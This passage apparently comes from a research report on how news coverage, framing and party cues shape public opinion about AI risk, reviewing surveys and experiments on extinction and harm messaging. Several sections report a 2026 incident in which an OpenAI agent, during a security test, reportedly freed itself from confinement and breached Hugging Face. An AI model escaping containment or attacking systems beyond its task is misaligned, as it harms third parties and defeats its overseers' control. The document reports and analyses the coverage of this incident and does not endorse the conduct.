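Piper and Pearman also asked whether each article carried a cautionary lesson. Such lessons were 15 percentage points more common in North America, but only 5 points more common after they adjusted for tone. That adjustment may remove too much. An article can be negative because its author is warning readers about AI, in which case tone is part of the difference rather than an alternative explanation for it. The comparison with non-AI articles is the stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on that adjustment.

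Coverage elsewhere varies. Constructive Institute's *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (2026) reports that 47% of 498 hand-coded articles about AI in Danish companies were positive. That subject is narrower, and stories about companies adopting a tool tend to be favorable.

### Extinction takes up little of the coverage

Before ChatGPT, newspapers mentioned AI's poor performance more often than any other danger. Of the 208 articles Vicsek and colleagues coded, over half mentioned AI's shortcomings, a quarter mentioned bias or inequality, five mentioned mass job loss, and only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence.

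Existential risk was still not a leading theme in early 2026. Of the 16 AI narratives CARMA tracked, including "AI as an existential threat," the top four were productivity, the need for guardrails, AI as a trusted partner and an arms race. In CARMA's analysis, the loss of human oversight was the leading risk in 2025, but cybercrime, misinformation, autonomous weapons and surveillance overtook it in the first half of 2026. The counts end in June, before the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation, so extinction probably received more attention later in the year than they suggest.

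The coding categories make it hard to measure how often news articles cover existential risk. In the study by Allaham and colleagues, 20% of American articles that reported harms mentioned "AI system safety, failures and limitations." That category includes both AI that might kill everyone and AI that fails at simple tasks, so very few of those articles may be about extinction.

Immediate harms also get covered more easily because they keep happening. Each deepfake scam gives reporters a specific event and a victim to interview. Human extinction from AI is only a forecast, so it becomes news mainly when someone prominent predicts it or an incident seems to foreshadow it. Coverage of extinction therefore comes in bursts, and a six-month average can hide a week of intense coverage.

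### Company voices

The Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources* examines eight months of AI reporting by six British outlets in 2018. Nearly 60% of the articles focused on new industry products, announcements and initiatives. A third relied on industry sources, almost twice the share that relied on academics and six times the share that relied on government.

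Executives are still prominent in news coverage. In CARMA's 2026 sample, chief executives made up 30% of the leading commentators, other senior executives 25%, and academics 14%. Coverage featuring chief executives was the most positive, although the public trusted academics more.

Whom a journalist quotes goes along with how the story comes out. Vicsek and colleagues sorted their articles by whether the people quoted had a stake in the AI product under discussion, counting university researchers who were describing their own inventions:

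| People quoted | Articles | Mainly benefits | Mainly costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people with a stake | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| People with a stake and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| Nobody with a stake | 41 | 12% | 71% |

The subject of a story may determine both its sources and its tone, since a reporter covering a product launch calls the developer and a reporter covering a wrongful arrest calls a lawyer. Company sources therefore don't necessarily make journalists optimistic, and journalists can also resist their influence. Among articles that quoted only people with a stake, 38% of those in the Times still stressed costs, compared with 7% in the Journal.

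By 2026, news stories that relied on company sources were no longer always positive about AI. Anthropic's share of the attention CARMA measured for AI companies rose from 4% in 2025 to 17%, mostly after public disputes with the US government over military AI and export controls. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who warned of catastrophe, became the third most prominent company leader, behind Elon Musk and Sam Altman. Journalists who depend on executives may now repeat their warnings as well as their optimism, and readers who distrust executives have a reason to doubt both.

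### Left-leaning and right-leaning outlets

American outlets on the left and right both warn about AI, but they emphasize different harms. Allaham and colleagues sorted 7,893 articles from 69 American news sites using the political ratings of Media Bias/Fact Check, a site that evaluates news sources. The percentages show how many of each side's harm-reporting articles mentioned a type of risk:

| Type of risk | Left | Right |
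|---|---|---|
| Economic, social and environmental harm | 37% | 26% |
| Malicious use | 36% | 43% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 25% | 36% |
| Misinformation | 22% | 21% |

The third row looks surprising because worry about discrimination is usually associated with the left, but the outlets covered different kinds of bias. Right-leaning outlets complained that chatbots were skewed against conservatives and that Google's Gemini depicted the founding fathers as people of color. Left-leaning outlets reported on mortgage algorithms that turned down applicants of color and on a pregnant woman whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition match. A Democrat and a Republican who both tell a pollster they worry about biased AI could therefore mean nearly opposite things.

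Stories about AI safety split similarly, with left-leaning outlets tending to write about systems that were unreliable or easy to misuse, and right-leaning outlets about systems powerful enough to wipe out humanity. Allaham and colleagues give examples rather than counts, and only about 460 of the articles came from sites rated "right." Still, the sample runs to October 2024, so some conservative media treated extinction as a respectable subject not long before President Trump called it a hoax.

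The gap also depends on which outlets a researcher calls right-leaning. On economic and environmental harm, sites rated "right-center" had the highest share of any group, at 40%, while sites rated "right" had the lowest. The Wall Street Journal's optimism may therefore reflect its business readership more than its politics.

### What people's news diets can reveal

If coverage shapes opinion, people who follow different news should hold different views. Brewer and colleagues tested this with a panel study. They surveyed 1,936 American adults in March 2020 and surveyed 1,205 of them again in September and October. They asked how often people followed technology news, watched science fiction and talked about new technology. They also measured support for AI on a scale from 0 to 4, using questions about developing, funding and banning it.

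People who followed technology news nearly every day became about 0.3 points more supportive over those six months than people who rarely followed it. The comparison adjusts for attitudes in March and for education, party, age and other traits. Because AI coverage was mostly positive in 2020, the result fits the idea that audiences adopt the frame they see most often.

Watching science fiction affected attitudes only in combination with other habits. Among science fiction fans, those who regularly talked about technology scored 1.77 on the support scale, and those who never did scored 2.65. Fans who also followed technology news were unusually supportive. These combinations explained less than one additional percentage point of the variation in attitudes.

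The first interview also included an open question about what came to mind when people thought of AI. About 13% gave a Pandora's box answer and 9% a social progress answer, whereas social progress was the more common frame in the news. Another 11% mentioned science fiction. Apparently, people either have fears about AI that did not come from the news or remember the frightening stories better.

These findings do not establish that the news changed anyone's mind. People may start reading technology news because they are becoming excited about AI. Adjusting for attitudes in March accounts for how people felt then, but not for whether their attitudes were already changing. Those who were already becoming more favorable to AI could have read more news and continued to become more favorable even if the articles had no effect.

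The adjustment is also imperfect because survey answers are noisy. Suppose two people give the same score in March, but one likes AI more than her answers suggest. If she also reads more technology news, her higher score in September will look like an effect of reading. Something else, such as a new job at a software company, could also change both reading habits and opinions. Also, the survey asked about technology news in general, so a daily reader might have seen mostly phone reviews.

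The findings may not carry over to 2026 either. Coverage is more negative now, and the simple theory predicts that heavy news readers should have soured on AI. In Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, people who said they knew a great deal about AI were more likely to be very concerned, which is consistent with that prediction. But in CARMA's survey of 19 countries, the share of people who trusted AI rose from 26% to 30% as coverage became more negative. Sanchis suggests that people increasingly judge AI by using it, which would fit Annenberg's finding that heavy users are less pessimistic. However, CARMA's international average is weak evidence about American news readers.

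### One attack, several stories

Coverage of the Hugging Face attack shows that journalists can frame the same facts differently. Scientific American published two articles about the attack on July 22, 2026. In *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*, Cameron (2026) wrote that the agent "ran amok during a security test" and freed itself from confinement. In *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, Stokel-Walker (2026) challenged that language, quoting Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey: "It was asked to do something, and it did it."

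The two articles assign responsibility differently. Saying that an agent "went rogue" makes it sound like the culprit, while saying that it cheated on an assigned task directs attention to the company that assigned the task. Woodward's version isn't obviously more reassuring, though, because a system that breaks into another company while pursuing an ordinary goal could be harder to guard against than one that malfunctions.

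A month later, OpenAI released a fuller report, and two outlets covered it on the same day. TechRadar's *OpenAI reveals more on Hugging Face AI hack incident* called the details "pretty disturbing stuff" and put the word "swarm" in the headline. Underhill's (2026) article for the security site eSecurity Planet, *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face*, had no alarming adjectives in its headline. Both outlets covered the same attack and the same report, so their headlines differ only because of journalists' choices.

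If Americans became more worried about AI that summer, they could have been responding to what the agents did, to how many stories they saw about it, or to words like "rogue" and "swarm." Existing polls can't distinguish between these causes. Quinnipiac's results were nearly the same in March and September, but there could have been a larger reaction between the two polls that faded by the second.

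Most databases of AI incidents are built from news reports, so they don't measure events separately from coverage. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs one of them. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that the monitor draws its incidents from news articles, with plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions. The AI Incident Database (2026) also acknowledges that its entries reflect what is prominent in reporting. If journalists lose interest in deepfake scams, both databases could record a decline while the number of scams stays the same. Police reports, court filings and mandatory disclosures by companies would give a better count of events.

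For the Hugging Face attack, researchers would need interviews with the same people before and after July 21, including questions about which outlets they follow and what they had heard. They would also need a daily record of how many stories each outlet ran and how it framed them. They could then compare people who had heavy coverage with people who had little:

$$\text{effect of extra coverage} \approx (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{heavy}} - (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{light}}$$

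Suppose concern rose six points among people whose usual outlets covered the attack heavily and two points among people whose outlets barely mentioned it. The extra coverage would account for about four points, provided that concern in the two groups had been moving in parallel before July. The other two points couldn't be attributed to the attack alone, because readers of the outlets that barely mentioned it could have heard about it from friends.

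The comparison would be more convincing if something unrelated to AI had determined who saw the story. For example, a hurricane or local murder trial might have pushed it off the front page in some cities but not others. Readers who missed the story would not have chosen to, so their earlier opinions of AI could not explain any difference between them and readers who saw it.

A news site could test the effect of the wording alone by showing TechRadar's headline to a random half of its visitors and eSecurity Planet's to the rest, then asking both groups how worried they are about AI.

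## What experiments show about the effect of framing

Researchers have run experiments much like that headline test, usually with paid survey-takers. Reading about AI's dangers makes people more negative about AI, at least for the next few minutes. The size of the effect depends on how long the text is, whether it contains new facts, and which question the researchers ask afterward.

### From one sentence to a whole article

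The March 2020 survey that Brewer and colleagues used to study news diets also contained an experiment, which Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) reported in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*. All 1,936 participants read a short definition of AI. Some then read a "social progress" sentence, that AI can make people safer, improve lives and solve many of the world's problems. Others read a "Pandora's box" sentence, that AI brings many dangers, will disrupt lives and "could spell the end of humanity." The rest read both sentences or neither. Participants then rated their support for AI on a scale from 0 to 4:

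| Text | Average support |
|---|---|
| Social progress | 2.59 |
| Both sentences | 2.55 |
| Neither | 2.50 |
| Pandora's box | 2.41 |

Only the difference between the top and bottom rows was too large to attribute to chance. It was 0.18 points, just under a fifth of the typical spread in people's answers. Neither sentence had a clear effect compared with no sentence.

The researchers also varied the pictures. People saw virtual assistants like Siri and Alexa, friendly personal robots, the menacing machines of the *Terminator* and *Avengers* films, or no picture. The pictures made no clear difference on their own, but they did when combined with the text. Support was highest (2.70) among people who read about social progress next to pictures of virtual assistants, and lowest (2.22) among those who read the Pandora's box sentence next to pictures of the film villains. This gap probably overstates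 the effect, because it compares the highest and lowest of 16 groups with only about 120 people in each.

A single sentence beginning "Some say" is a weak treatment. A larger American experiment in May 2024 used mock news articles of just over 400 words. One article described how AI would improve jobs, health care, public safety and education, and the other described how it would harm them. A control group read only a definition of AI.

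An article about AI's risks changed opinions more than one about its benefits. On a 7-point scale, the risk article lowered people's expectations of AI's impact on daily life by 0.80 points, while the benefit article raised them by 0.40. The risk article also lowered support for developing AI further by 0.67 points, while the benefit article raised it by 0.24. Only the risk article changed views on federal regulation, which people rated 0.21 points more important after reading it. It also lowered their confidence that science solves more problems than it creates.

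The way this experiment excluded participants could have inflated some of those numbers. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but this rule could not remove anyone from the control group, which had no article to read. The control group ended up with 1,330 people, while the benefit and risk groups had 829 and 877. If the three groups started out the same size, more than a third of the people assigned an article are missing from the results. Those who remained may have been more patient or more interested in AI than the control group. It is safer to compare the two article groups with each other, since the rule applied to both. Their expectations of AI's impact differed by 1.2 points.

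Each article also bundled many arguments together. The experiment can't show whether job losses, surveillance or something else did the persuading.

### Beliefs move more than policy views

A narrower experiment shows how quickly an effect weakens as the questions move away from the text. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, tested messages about AI and the environment on 2,142 Americans. They preregistered the experiment, which means that they recorded their predictions before collecting the data. Some participants read that AI saves energy, for example in buildings. Others read that AI uses as much electricity as whole countries. (The researchers also varied whether a scientist or a journalist delivered the message, which made little difference.)

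Participants rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to 100. The control group averaged about 9. The positive text raised that average by 21 points. The negative text lowered it by 29, so a few paragraphs moved it from mildly favorable to clearly unfavorable. The negative text also lowered expectations of what AI would do for humanity in general by 11 points, while the positive text had no such broader effect.

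Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies rose by only 5 points after the negative text. The researchers had predicted a rise and tested only for that. The result passed their test but would have narrowly failed one that allowed for change in either direction.

The two experiments used different scales, but dividing each change by the length of its scale makes them roughly comparable:

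| Experiment | Opinion after the negative text | Change | Share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brodeur and colleagues | AI's effect on the environment | −29.4 | 15% |
| May 2024 articles | AI's effect on jobs, health care and so on | −0.80 | 13% |
| May 2024 articles | Support for developing AI | −0.67 | 11% |
| Brodeur and colleagues | AI's effect on humanity | −10.5 | 5% |
| May 2024 articles | Importance of federal regulation | +0.21 | 4% |
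| Brodeur and colleagues | Support for environmental regulation | +5.4 | 3% |

The texts moved beliefs about their own subject the most and views on regulation the least. The weighted-sum model of opinion predicts this. Someone who learns that AI uses a lot of electricity changes one value in the sum, but her view of regulation also depends on what she thinks of government, business and China. Support for regulation also had less room to rise because many people already favored it.

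Support for subsidizing AI-enabled heating and cooling systems was the exception, rising by 15 points after the positive text. This still fits the pattern, because the text was about energy savings in buildings and so came close to arguing for the policy itself.

FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) covers the most frames. The institute, an American nonprofit that advises campaigners on communication, tested 32 short texts on 7,867 adults. It published the results in May 2026 but ran the surveys between July 2022 and March 2023, when many participants had never used a chatbot. All the texts were about everyday uses of AI and its biased results, so the results provide little evidence about how framing affects opinion on existential risk.

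The framings had modest effects. Agreement that biased generative AI causes harm was 1.75% higher than in the control group among people who read a description of AI as an "echo" of society's biases, a difference too small to rule out chance. It was 6.5% higher when the description added that AI echoes the interests of powerful people. Agreement that AI doesn't need humans was about 4% to 6% lower among people who read texts about those who design and run AI systems.

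FrameWorks also measured support for policies, but all the results it graphs to support its advice are about people's understanding of AI. It tested 32 texts on five groups of questions, which makes at least 160 comparisons. At the usual 5% threshold, about eight of those would look like effects even if none of the texts had any effect, so the individual results are best treated as leads for further testing.

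### Whether extinction warnings crowd out other harms

Some critics object to extinction warnings because the warnings persuade people. They argue that people have limited attention, so worrying about a hypothetical superintelligence leaves less of it for biased software or deepfakes. This is the *distraction hypothesis*. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how the public debates risk, quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today."

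*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered experiments run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, all American except for 1,500 Britons in the second. Depending on their group, participants saw five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI's existential threats, immediate harms or benefits. A control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the quality of the writing would not differ between groups.

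Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of harm, how likely the harm was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. If the distraction hypothesis is right, headlines about existential threats should lower the ratings of immediate harms:

| Rating, after existential headlines | First test | Repeat in the third study |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability for existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
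| AI's capability for immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12* |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | −0.42* | +0.11* |

The asterisks mark results that could be due to chance after correcting for the number of tests. The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses, and about three would pass an uncorrected 5% test even if the headlines had no effect.

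Only one of the six results for immediate harms suggests that existential headlines distract people from those harms. It just missed significance after the correction and did not recur in the third study, which was larger. A rough calculation from that study's published figures suggests that the headlines are unlikely to have lowered ratings of either likelihood or impact by more than about 0.2 points on the 10-point scales. Existential headlines therefore don't seem to make people take immediate harms much less seriously.

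This is good evidence about what individuals think, but the critics were also worried about newspapers, funders and legislators. A reader can rate two dangers as serious, but a committee with time for only one hearing has to choose between them. The first two studies also asked people to rank the risks, but the published test of distraction relies on the ratings. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes gave a more cautious conclusion than the one in the paper's title, saying that the discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" happening at the expense of present problems.

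In every experimental group, people rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, even right after reading about extinction. They rated the potential impact of the two about the same, which is odd because existential harms could kill everyone. Perhaps some participants were rating the impact of an outcome they didn't believe would happen, or used the top of the scale for anything very bad.

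### New facts or new wording?

In most of these experiments, the groups read different facts, so learning rather than framing explains much of the change in their opinions. In the environmental experiment, participants who read either text rated themselves as less informed about AI and the environment than the control group did, by about four or five points out of 100, perhaps because they had realized how much they didn't know.

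*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing wording alone. The researchers took published explanations of AI and wrote two versions of each, with the same content. For example, they wrote in one version that nobody understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do," and in the other that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them." Participants read packets of seven or eight pages, some about language models and others about recommendation systems, such as the one that picks films on Netflix. The researchers kept only the 815 people who passed a reading test.

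The humanlike wording made no substantial difference to whom people blamed for harm, whether they feared losing control of AI, or what they thought of its effect on society. The researchers used a statistical method that can provide evidence that an effect is absent, rather than only fail to find one. Another group of 97 people read real articles about catastrophic risks, including a comparison between AI and nuclear weapons. Their views changed substantially, which shows that the survey could detect a change.

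Alan Woodward objected to saying that OpenAI's agent "went rogue" when it attacked Hugging Face. If humanlike language has little effect, his objection may be factually correct but matter little for public opinion. However, the texts that Hou and colleagues edited were deliberately neutral explanations, whereas "rogue" implies blame as well as a mind. They also note that small effects could build up in people who read such language every day.

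Together, the experiments provide strong evidence that people respond to what they read about AI, but much weaker evidence that they respond to how writers phrase it.

### Surveys with no control group

The most quoted figures on extinction messages come from surveys that asked people the same question before and after they read or watched one. Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns for awareness of existential risks, ran ten such surveys with 50 people each in December 2022. On average, the American and Dutch participants put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a century at 13.5% beforehand and 20.3% afterward.

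Some of the 6.8-point increase might have occurred without the articles and videos. A person who gives a number, spends ten minutes on a video about killer AI and then gets the same question again can guess what the researchers hope to see, and may answer accordingly. She may also think harder the second time, or remember her first answer imprecisely. With a control group that watched an unrelated video, the researchers could measure how much answers change for such reasons and subtract that amount. Without one, we don't know whether the articles and videos explain most of the 6.8 points or only some of them.

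For its other main measure, the group asked people twice to list three events that could cause human extinction. It counted anyone who added AI or moved it up the second time as having gained awareness, which 40% did on average. Only about 7% had listed AI the first time, so almost nobody could have dropped it or moved it down. People who have just watched a video about AI will also find it easy to name AI, which shows that they remember the video but not necessarily that they believe it.

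A follow-up in April 2023 tested seven media items on 350 Americans. According to Existential Risk Observatory, a Time article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of halting AI development, raised the average extinction estimate by 11 points, while a Fox News article raised it by about 4. The group suggested that trusted outlets are more persuasive, since over 80% of participants expressed some trust in outlets like Time and The Economist and under 60% in Fox News. But a second Time article also raised the estimate by only about 4 points, so the outlet can't be the whole explanation.

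With 50 people per item, even the gap between 11 and 4 is uncertain. Suppose individual changes typically vary by 20 points around the average. The average of 50 people then has a standard error of 20/√50, or about 2.8 points, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 4 points. The 7-point gap is less than twice that, so it could be due to chance.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) used the same design to survey 89 people who attended a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% before the event to 70% after it. Attendees chose to be there, so the result can't be generalized to the public.

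Among attendees who knew little about the topic, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the self-described experts raised theirs, and 20% lowered it. The newcomers probably heard arguments that the experts had already taken into account. Politeness toward the speakers is a less likely explanation, because it would have to have influenced newcomers much more than experts.

### The dispute over leading with extinction

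People who want stricter AI rules disagree about whether to talk about extinction. The case against doing so relies mainly on *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025). Its four authors work for organizations that try to influence policy or public opinion. They share the fear of existential risk but argue that campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead.

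Researchers tested 18 messages, three for each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans on October 20 and 21, 2025. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four of the messages and picked the most and least compelling. This method, called maximum difference scaling (MaxDiff), forces people to choose between messages, as ranking issues does.

Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall and last or second-to-last in most groups, though they ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations for this low ranking: people push away reminders of their own death, underestimate how fast exponential growth is, and struggle to care about a danger unlike anything in their own lives.

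Social Change Lab, a British research group that studies protest movements, ran a second test, with similar results. It was a randomized trial of 11 arguments about AI on 3,467 British adults. In ZNetwork's *The data center fight is going global*, the group reports that arguments about environmental harm increased people's willingness to act the most and arguments about extinction the least. Job losses ranked much lower than environmental harm, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on either study's top-ranked argument. Anger was the emotion most closely tied to action, but the researchers assigned people arguments, not emotions, so people who were ready to act may have been angrier to begin with.

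Neither test shows that extinction messages fail to persuade. MaxDiff only ranks messages against each other. If a message about jobs got 10 more people in 100 to sign a petition and a message about extinction got 8 more, the extinction message would lose nearly every comparison despite working almost as well. The ranking would be the same if the extinction message got nobody to sign. Participants were also predicting what would move them to act, which people are not very good at.

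Three messages are also a small sample of what someone could say about extinction. In the mental health theme, one badly received message, about an AI therapist who made a user doubt what was real, lowered the average for the whole theme. Without it, the average would have been zero, meaning that people picked the theme's messages as best and worst about equally often.

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon's warning about extinction drew a huge audience, contrary to Trippenbach and colleagues' earlier claim that appeals to such distant threats "struggle to capture attention." Politico's poll that month found that most Americans took the risk seriously.

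This counts against their explanation that people reject extinction messages because they can't bear to think about death, since Coxon's posts should then have failed like the others. It does less damage to the explanation that people reject the messages because nothing like extinction has ever happened. The Hugging Face attack in July would already have weakened that objection by giving people something to picture.

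Focus groups held that summer support the second explanation. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes sessions in which participants recorded their reactions while listening to a script. In late July, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as reasons to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, the researchers replaced the executives' warnings with the story of the Hugging Face attack, which most participants had never heard of. Many were horrified, and future risks that had sounded like scaremongering began to seem plausible.

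This was not a randomized test. The researchers also changed other parts of the script, for example by admitting that the danger sounded like science fiction, and a few focus groups don't represent the country. Still, the result suggests that the October 2025 ranking could be out of date. A repeat of the MaxDiff test would need to include extinction messages that mention a real incident.

The September surge doesn't refute the advice about mobilization, however. In November, voters still ranked AI low, while opponents of data centers won nearly all their local votes. Many people had heard the extinction warning, and many took it seriously, but they went to town meetings because of nearby data centers. A campaign that needs many people to give up an evening should probably start with a local issue. The Social Change Lab acknowledges in its Manifund funding proposal, *How to mobilize people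 on AI risk*, that messages which work in an experiment may not mobilize anyone outside it, though the data center votes are somewhat reassuring on that point.

The argument that AI poses an existential risk seems to have persuaded some politicians, although it did not move the public. *Big bang, low bar* notes that existential risk from AI had reached the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament by the time of Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that public searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low throughout that period. In Britain, the campaign group ControlAI used arguments about catastrophic risk to persuade over a hundred parliamentarians from several parties to publicly back AI safety measures.

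The difference may arise because legislators can spend an hour with an expert and ask questions, while most citizens get a headline. Legislators are also expected to deal with unlikely disasters, and they can act by signing a statement. But none of these studies randomly assigned legislators to hear different arguments, so the politicians who backed ControlAI may have been the ones who already agreed. Signing a statement is also easy compared with voting for a law that a well-funded industry opposes, which legislators may not do unless voters care about the issue.

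Campaigners could use different messages for the two audiences, but then they might win the wrong law. People angry about electricity bills may demand limits on data centers and lose interest once they get them, leaving no rule on testing dangerous models. In the Engagious sessions, participants supported the proposed policies, including government safety tests and mandatory incident reporting, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. If that holds more widely, campaigners can ask the public to support the safety rules directly and discuss extinction only with people who want to.

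### Why effects may be smaller outside the laboratory

Participants in these experiments had to read the text they were given. The May 2024 experiment and FrameWorks both required them to spend at least 30 seconds on it, and Hou and colleagues excluded people who failed a quiz. People who come across an article on their phones don't have to read it. If one in ten Americans had read the May 2024 risk article, and each reader's support for AI had dropped by the full 0.67 points, average support across the country would have fallen by about 0.07 points on the 7-point scale, too little for an ordinary poll to detect.

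Outside the laboratory, people usually choose the articles they read. Someone who clicks on a story about AI ending the world is likely to be worried already, so the story has less room to change their opinion. An experiment also includes people who would have scrolled past the story, and their opinions may be the easiest to change.

Most experiments also give each participant only one side, whereas in real life people can see both a warning from Amodei and a post from Trump. In experiments on other political issues, the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman found that a frame presented alone can shift opinion in its direction, but that two convincing, opposing frames tend to cancel out and leave people near their original views. How convincing people found a frame mattered more than how often they heard it. An unconvincing frame could even push people away from its position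 when they also heard a convincing opposing one.

Only one of the AI experiments, by Bingaman and colleagues, gave a group both sides. That group's average support, 2.55, fell between the averages for the groups that read only one side and close to the average for people who read neither. This would fit the two frames cancelling each other out, but each frame alone had such a small effect that there was hardly anything to cancel, and the researchers did not count the result as evidence of cancellation.

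Framing effects also fade. In later experiments, Chong and Druckman separated opposing messages by days or weeks. Most people gave more weight to the message they had heard last, because the effect of the earlier one had largely worn off. People who had thought carefully about the first message were more likely to stick with it.

Ellen, the bus driver, turned against a slowdown of AI development when an article about China raised the weight she gives to competition from 0.5 to 0.7. Suppose half of the extra weight fades each week. After two weeks, the weight on competition is 0.55, which leaves 0.45 for safety. With her ratings of +4 for safety and −3 for competition, her opinion is 0.45 × 4 − 0.55 × 3 = +0.15, so she narrowly supports a slowdown again without having read anything more.

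If she then reads an equally strong article about the dangers of AI, the weight on competition drops by 0.2, to 0.35, and her opinion rises to 0.65 × 4 − 0.35 × 3 = +1.55. Had she read both articles on the same afternoon, they would have canceled out and left her at her original +0.5. A pollster could therefore find Ellen opposed, indifferent or supportive, depending on what she read last and how long ago. This is one way individual answers can change a lot while the national total stays flat, as happened in Annenberg's surveys.

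These experiments measured opinions about AI right after participants read the material, so it is unknown how fast the effects fade. The Existential Risk Observatory cites earlier research suggesting that about half of such an effect persists, but it didn't contact its own participants again. Interviewing participants a second time a month later would be cheap, and researchers would learn more from it than from testing another message.

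Research on climate change gives a further reason for caution. In *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, Voelkel and colleagues (2026) retested three of the best-known strategies for persuading people about climate change. In five replications with 3,216 participants, they found only limited evidence that the strategies worked. Researchers have been testing climate messages for much longer than AI messages, and most of the AI results above have never been repeated by anyone else. Hoes and Gilardi did repeat the finding that existential headlines make AI seem more capable of existential harm, and of the AI results, it has the best claim to have held up when repeated.

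Real effects could be larger than those in the laboratory because news coverage repeats a message for weeks, friends pass it on, and an actual attack by AI agents is more convincing than a mock article about one. No experiment has tried to reproduce anything like September 2026, when Americans heard about Coxon's resignation, Amodei's essay and the president's reply within a week. But nearly all the experiments took place before the summer of 2026, and many participants were hearing these arguments for the first time. People who have since heard them many times may be harder to persuade in either direction.

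## How party leaders can turn a shared worry into a party divide

With his reply that week, Trump showed Republicans where he stood on a subject that had barely divided the parties. Early in 2026, supporters of both parties had been almost equally likely to tell Annenberg that the government had done too little to regulate AI. It is unusual for the parties to agree about regulating an industry, though ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse* overstates the contrast by citing gaps of 65 to 76 percentage points on almost every other issue. Only the most divisive issues produce gaps that large. Party leaders can disrupt such agreement without giving people any new information about AI.

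### How a party cue works

The political scientist John Zaller argued in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) that a message changes someone's opinion only if the person first receives it and then accepts it. A party cue has to get through both stages:

1. A leader takes a stand that people can recognize, such as calling AI risk a hoax.
2. News outlets report it as a party's position and not just one person's.
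3. Supporters who follow politics hear it first, and some adopt it. They may trust the leader to share their values and know more than they do, or they may simply want to side with their party.
4. Opponents hear it too, and some move the other way because they distrust the leader.

The process can fail at any point. The leader may be vague, other leaders of the same party may contradict him, and supporters may not follow the news or may already have a firm opinion.

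A leader's cue can also reach opponents better than supporters. *Trump and AI* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters on September 15 and 16, asked whether Trump put innovation or safety first. He had just spent a day posting about the AI "hoax," but only 42% of Republicans said innovation, compared with 63% of Democrats. Another 28% of Republicans said safety, and 30% were not sure. Some Republicans may have been reluctant to say that a president they like puts safety second, but many probably didn't know his position.

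A wide gap between the parties can open when only a few people change their minds. Suppose a cue leads ten of every 100 Republicans to stop calling AI's risks very serious and six of every 100 Democrats to start. The gap grows by 16 points, even though 90% of Republicans and 94% of Democrats give the same answer as before.

### Experiments with and without party labels

Trump's cues have moved Republicans on policies unrelated to AI. He had taken both liberal and conservative positions on several policies, so in early 2017 the political scientists Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope could truthfully tell some Republicans that he backed the liberal position and others that he backed the conservative one. Many followed him in either direction, especially those who knew little about politics.

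Few experiments attach a real party's name to a claim about AI risk, and the largest related experiment left party names out. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024 for *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*. Randomly chosen participants read one of three statements about automation and AI by an invented politician, while a control group read none. The optimistic statement predicted new jobs and promised to promote the technology, the pessimistic one predicted job losses and promised to protect workers, and the balanced one combined the two.

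In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on automation and AI, and 45% were willing to sign one of three petitions on the website Change.org. The statements changed those shares by a few percentage points:

| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Mention job losses as a reason | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
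| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | no clear change |

The statements mostly changed the views of people who had disagreed with them. The optimistic one reduced demand for intervention only among pessimists, and the pessimistic one raised worry about jobs mainly among optimists. Participants' political ideology made no clear difference. Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicizing AI reduces both polarization and people's willingness to act.

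That conclusion may not hold for real politicians. Without a party label, participants had little to judge except the argument. If the optimistic statement had come from Trump, a pessimistic Democrat would have had a reason to reject it and a pessimistic Republican a reason to accept it, so the same text could have pushed the parties apart. When the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, they found no remaining differences in policy views, but a real leader can repeat a position every day.

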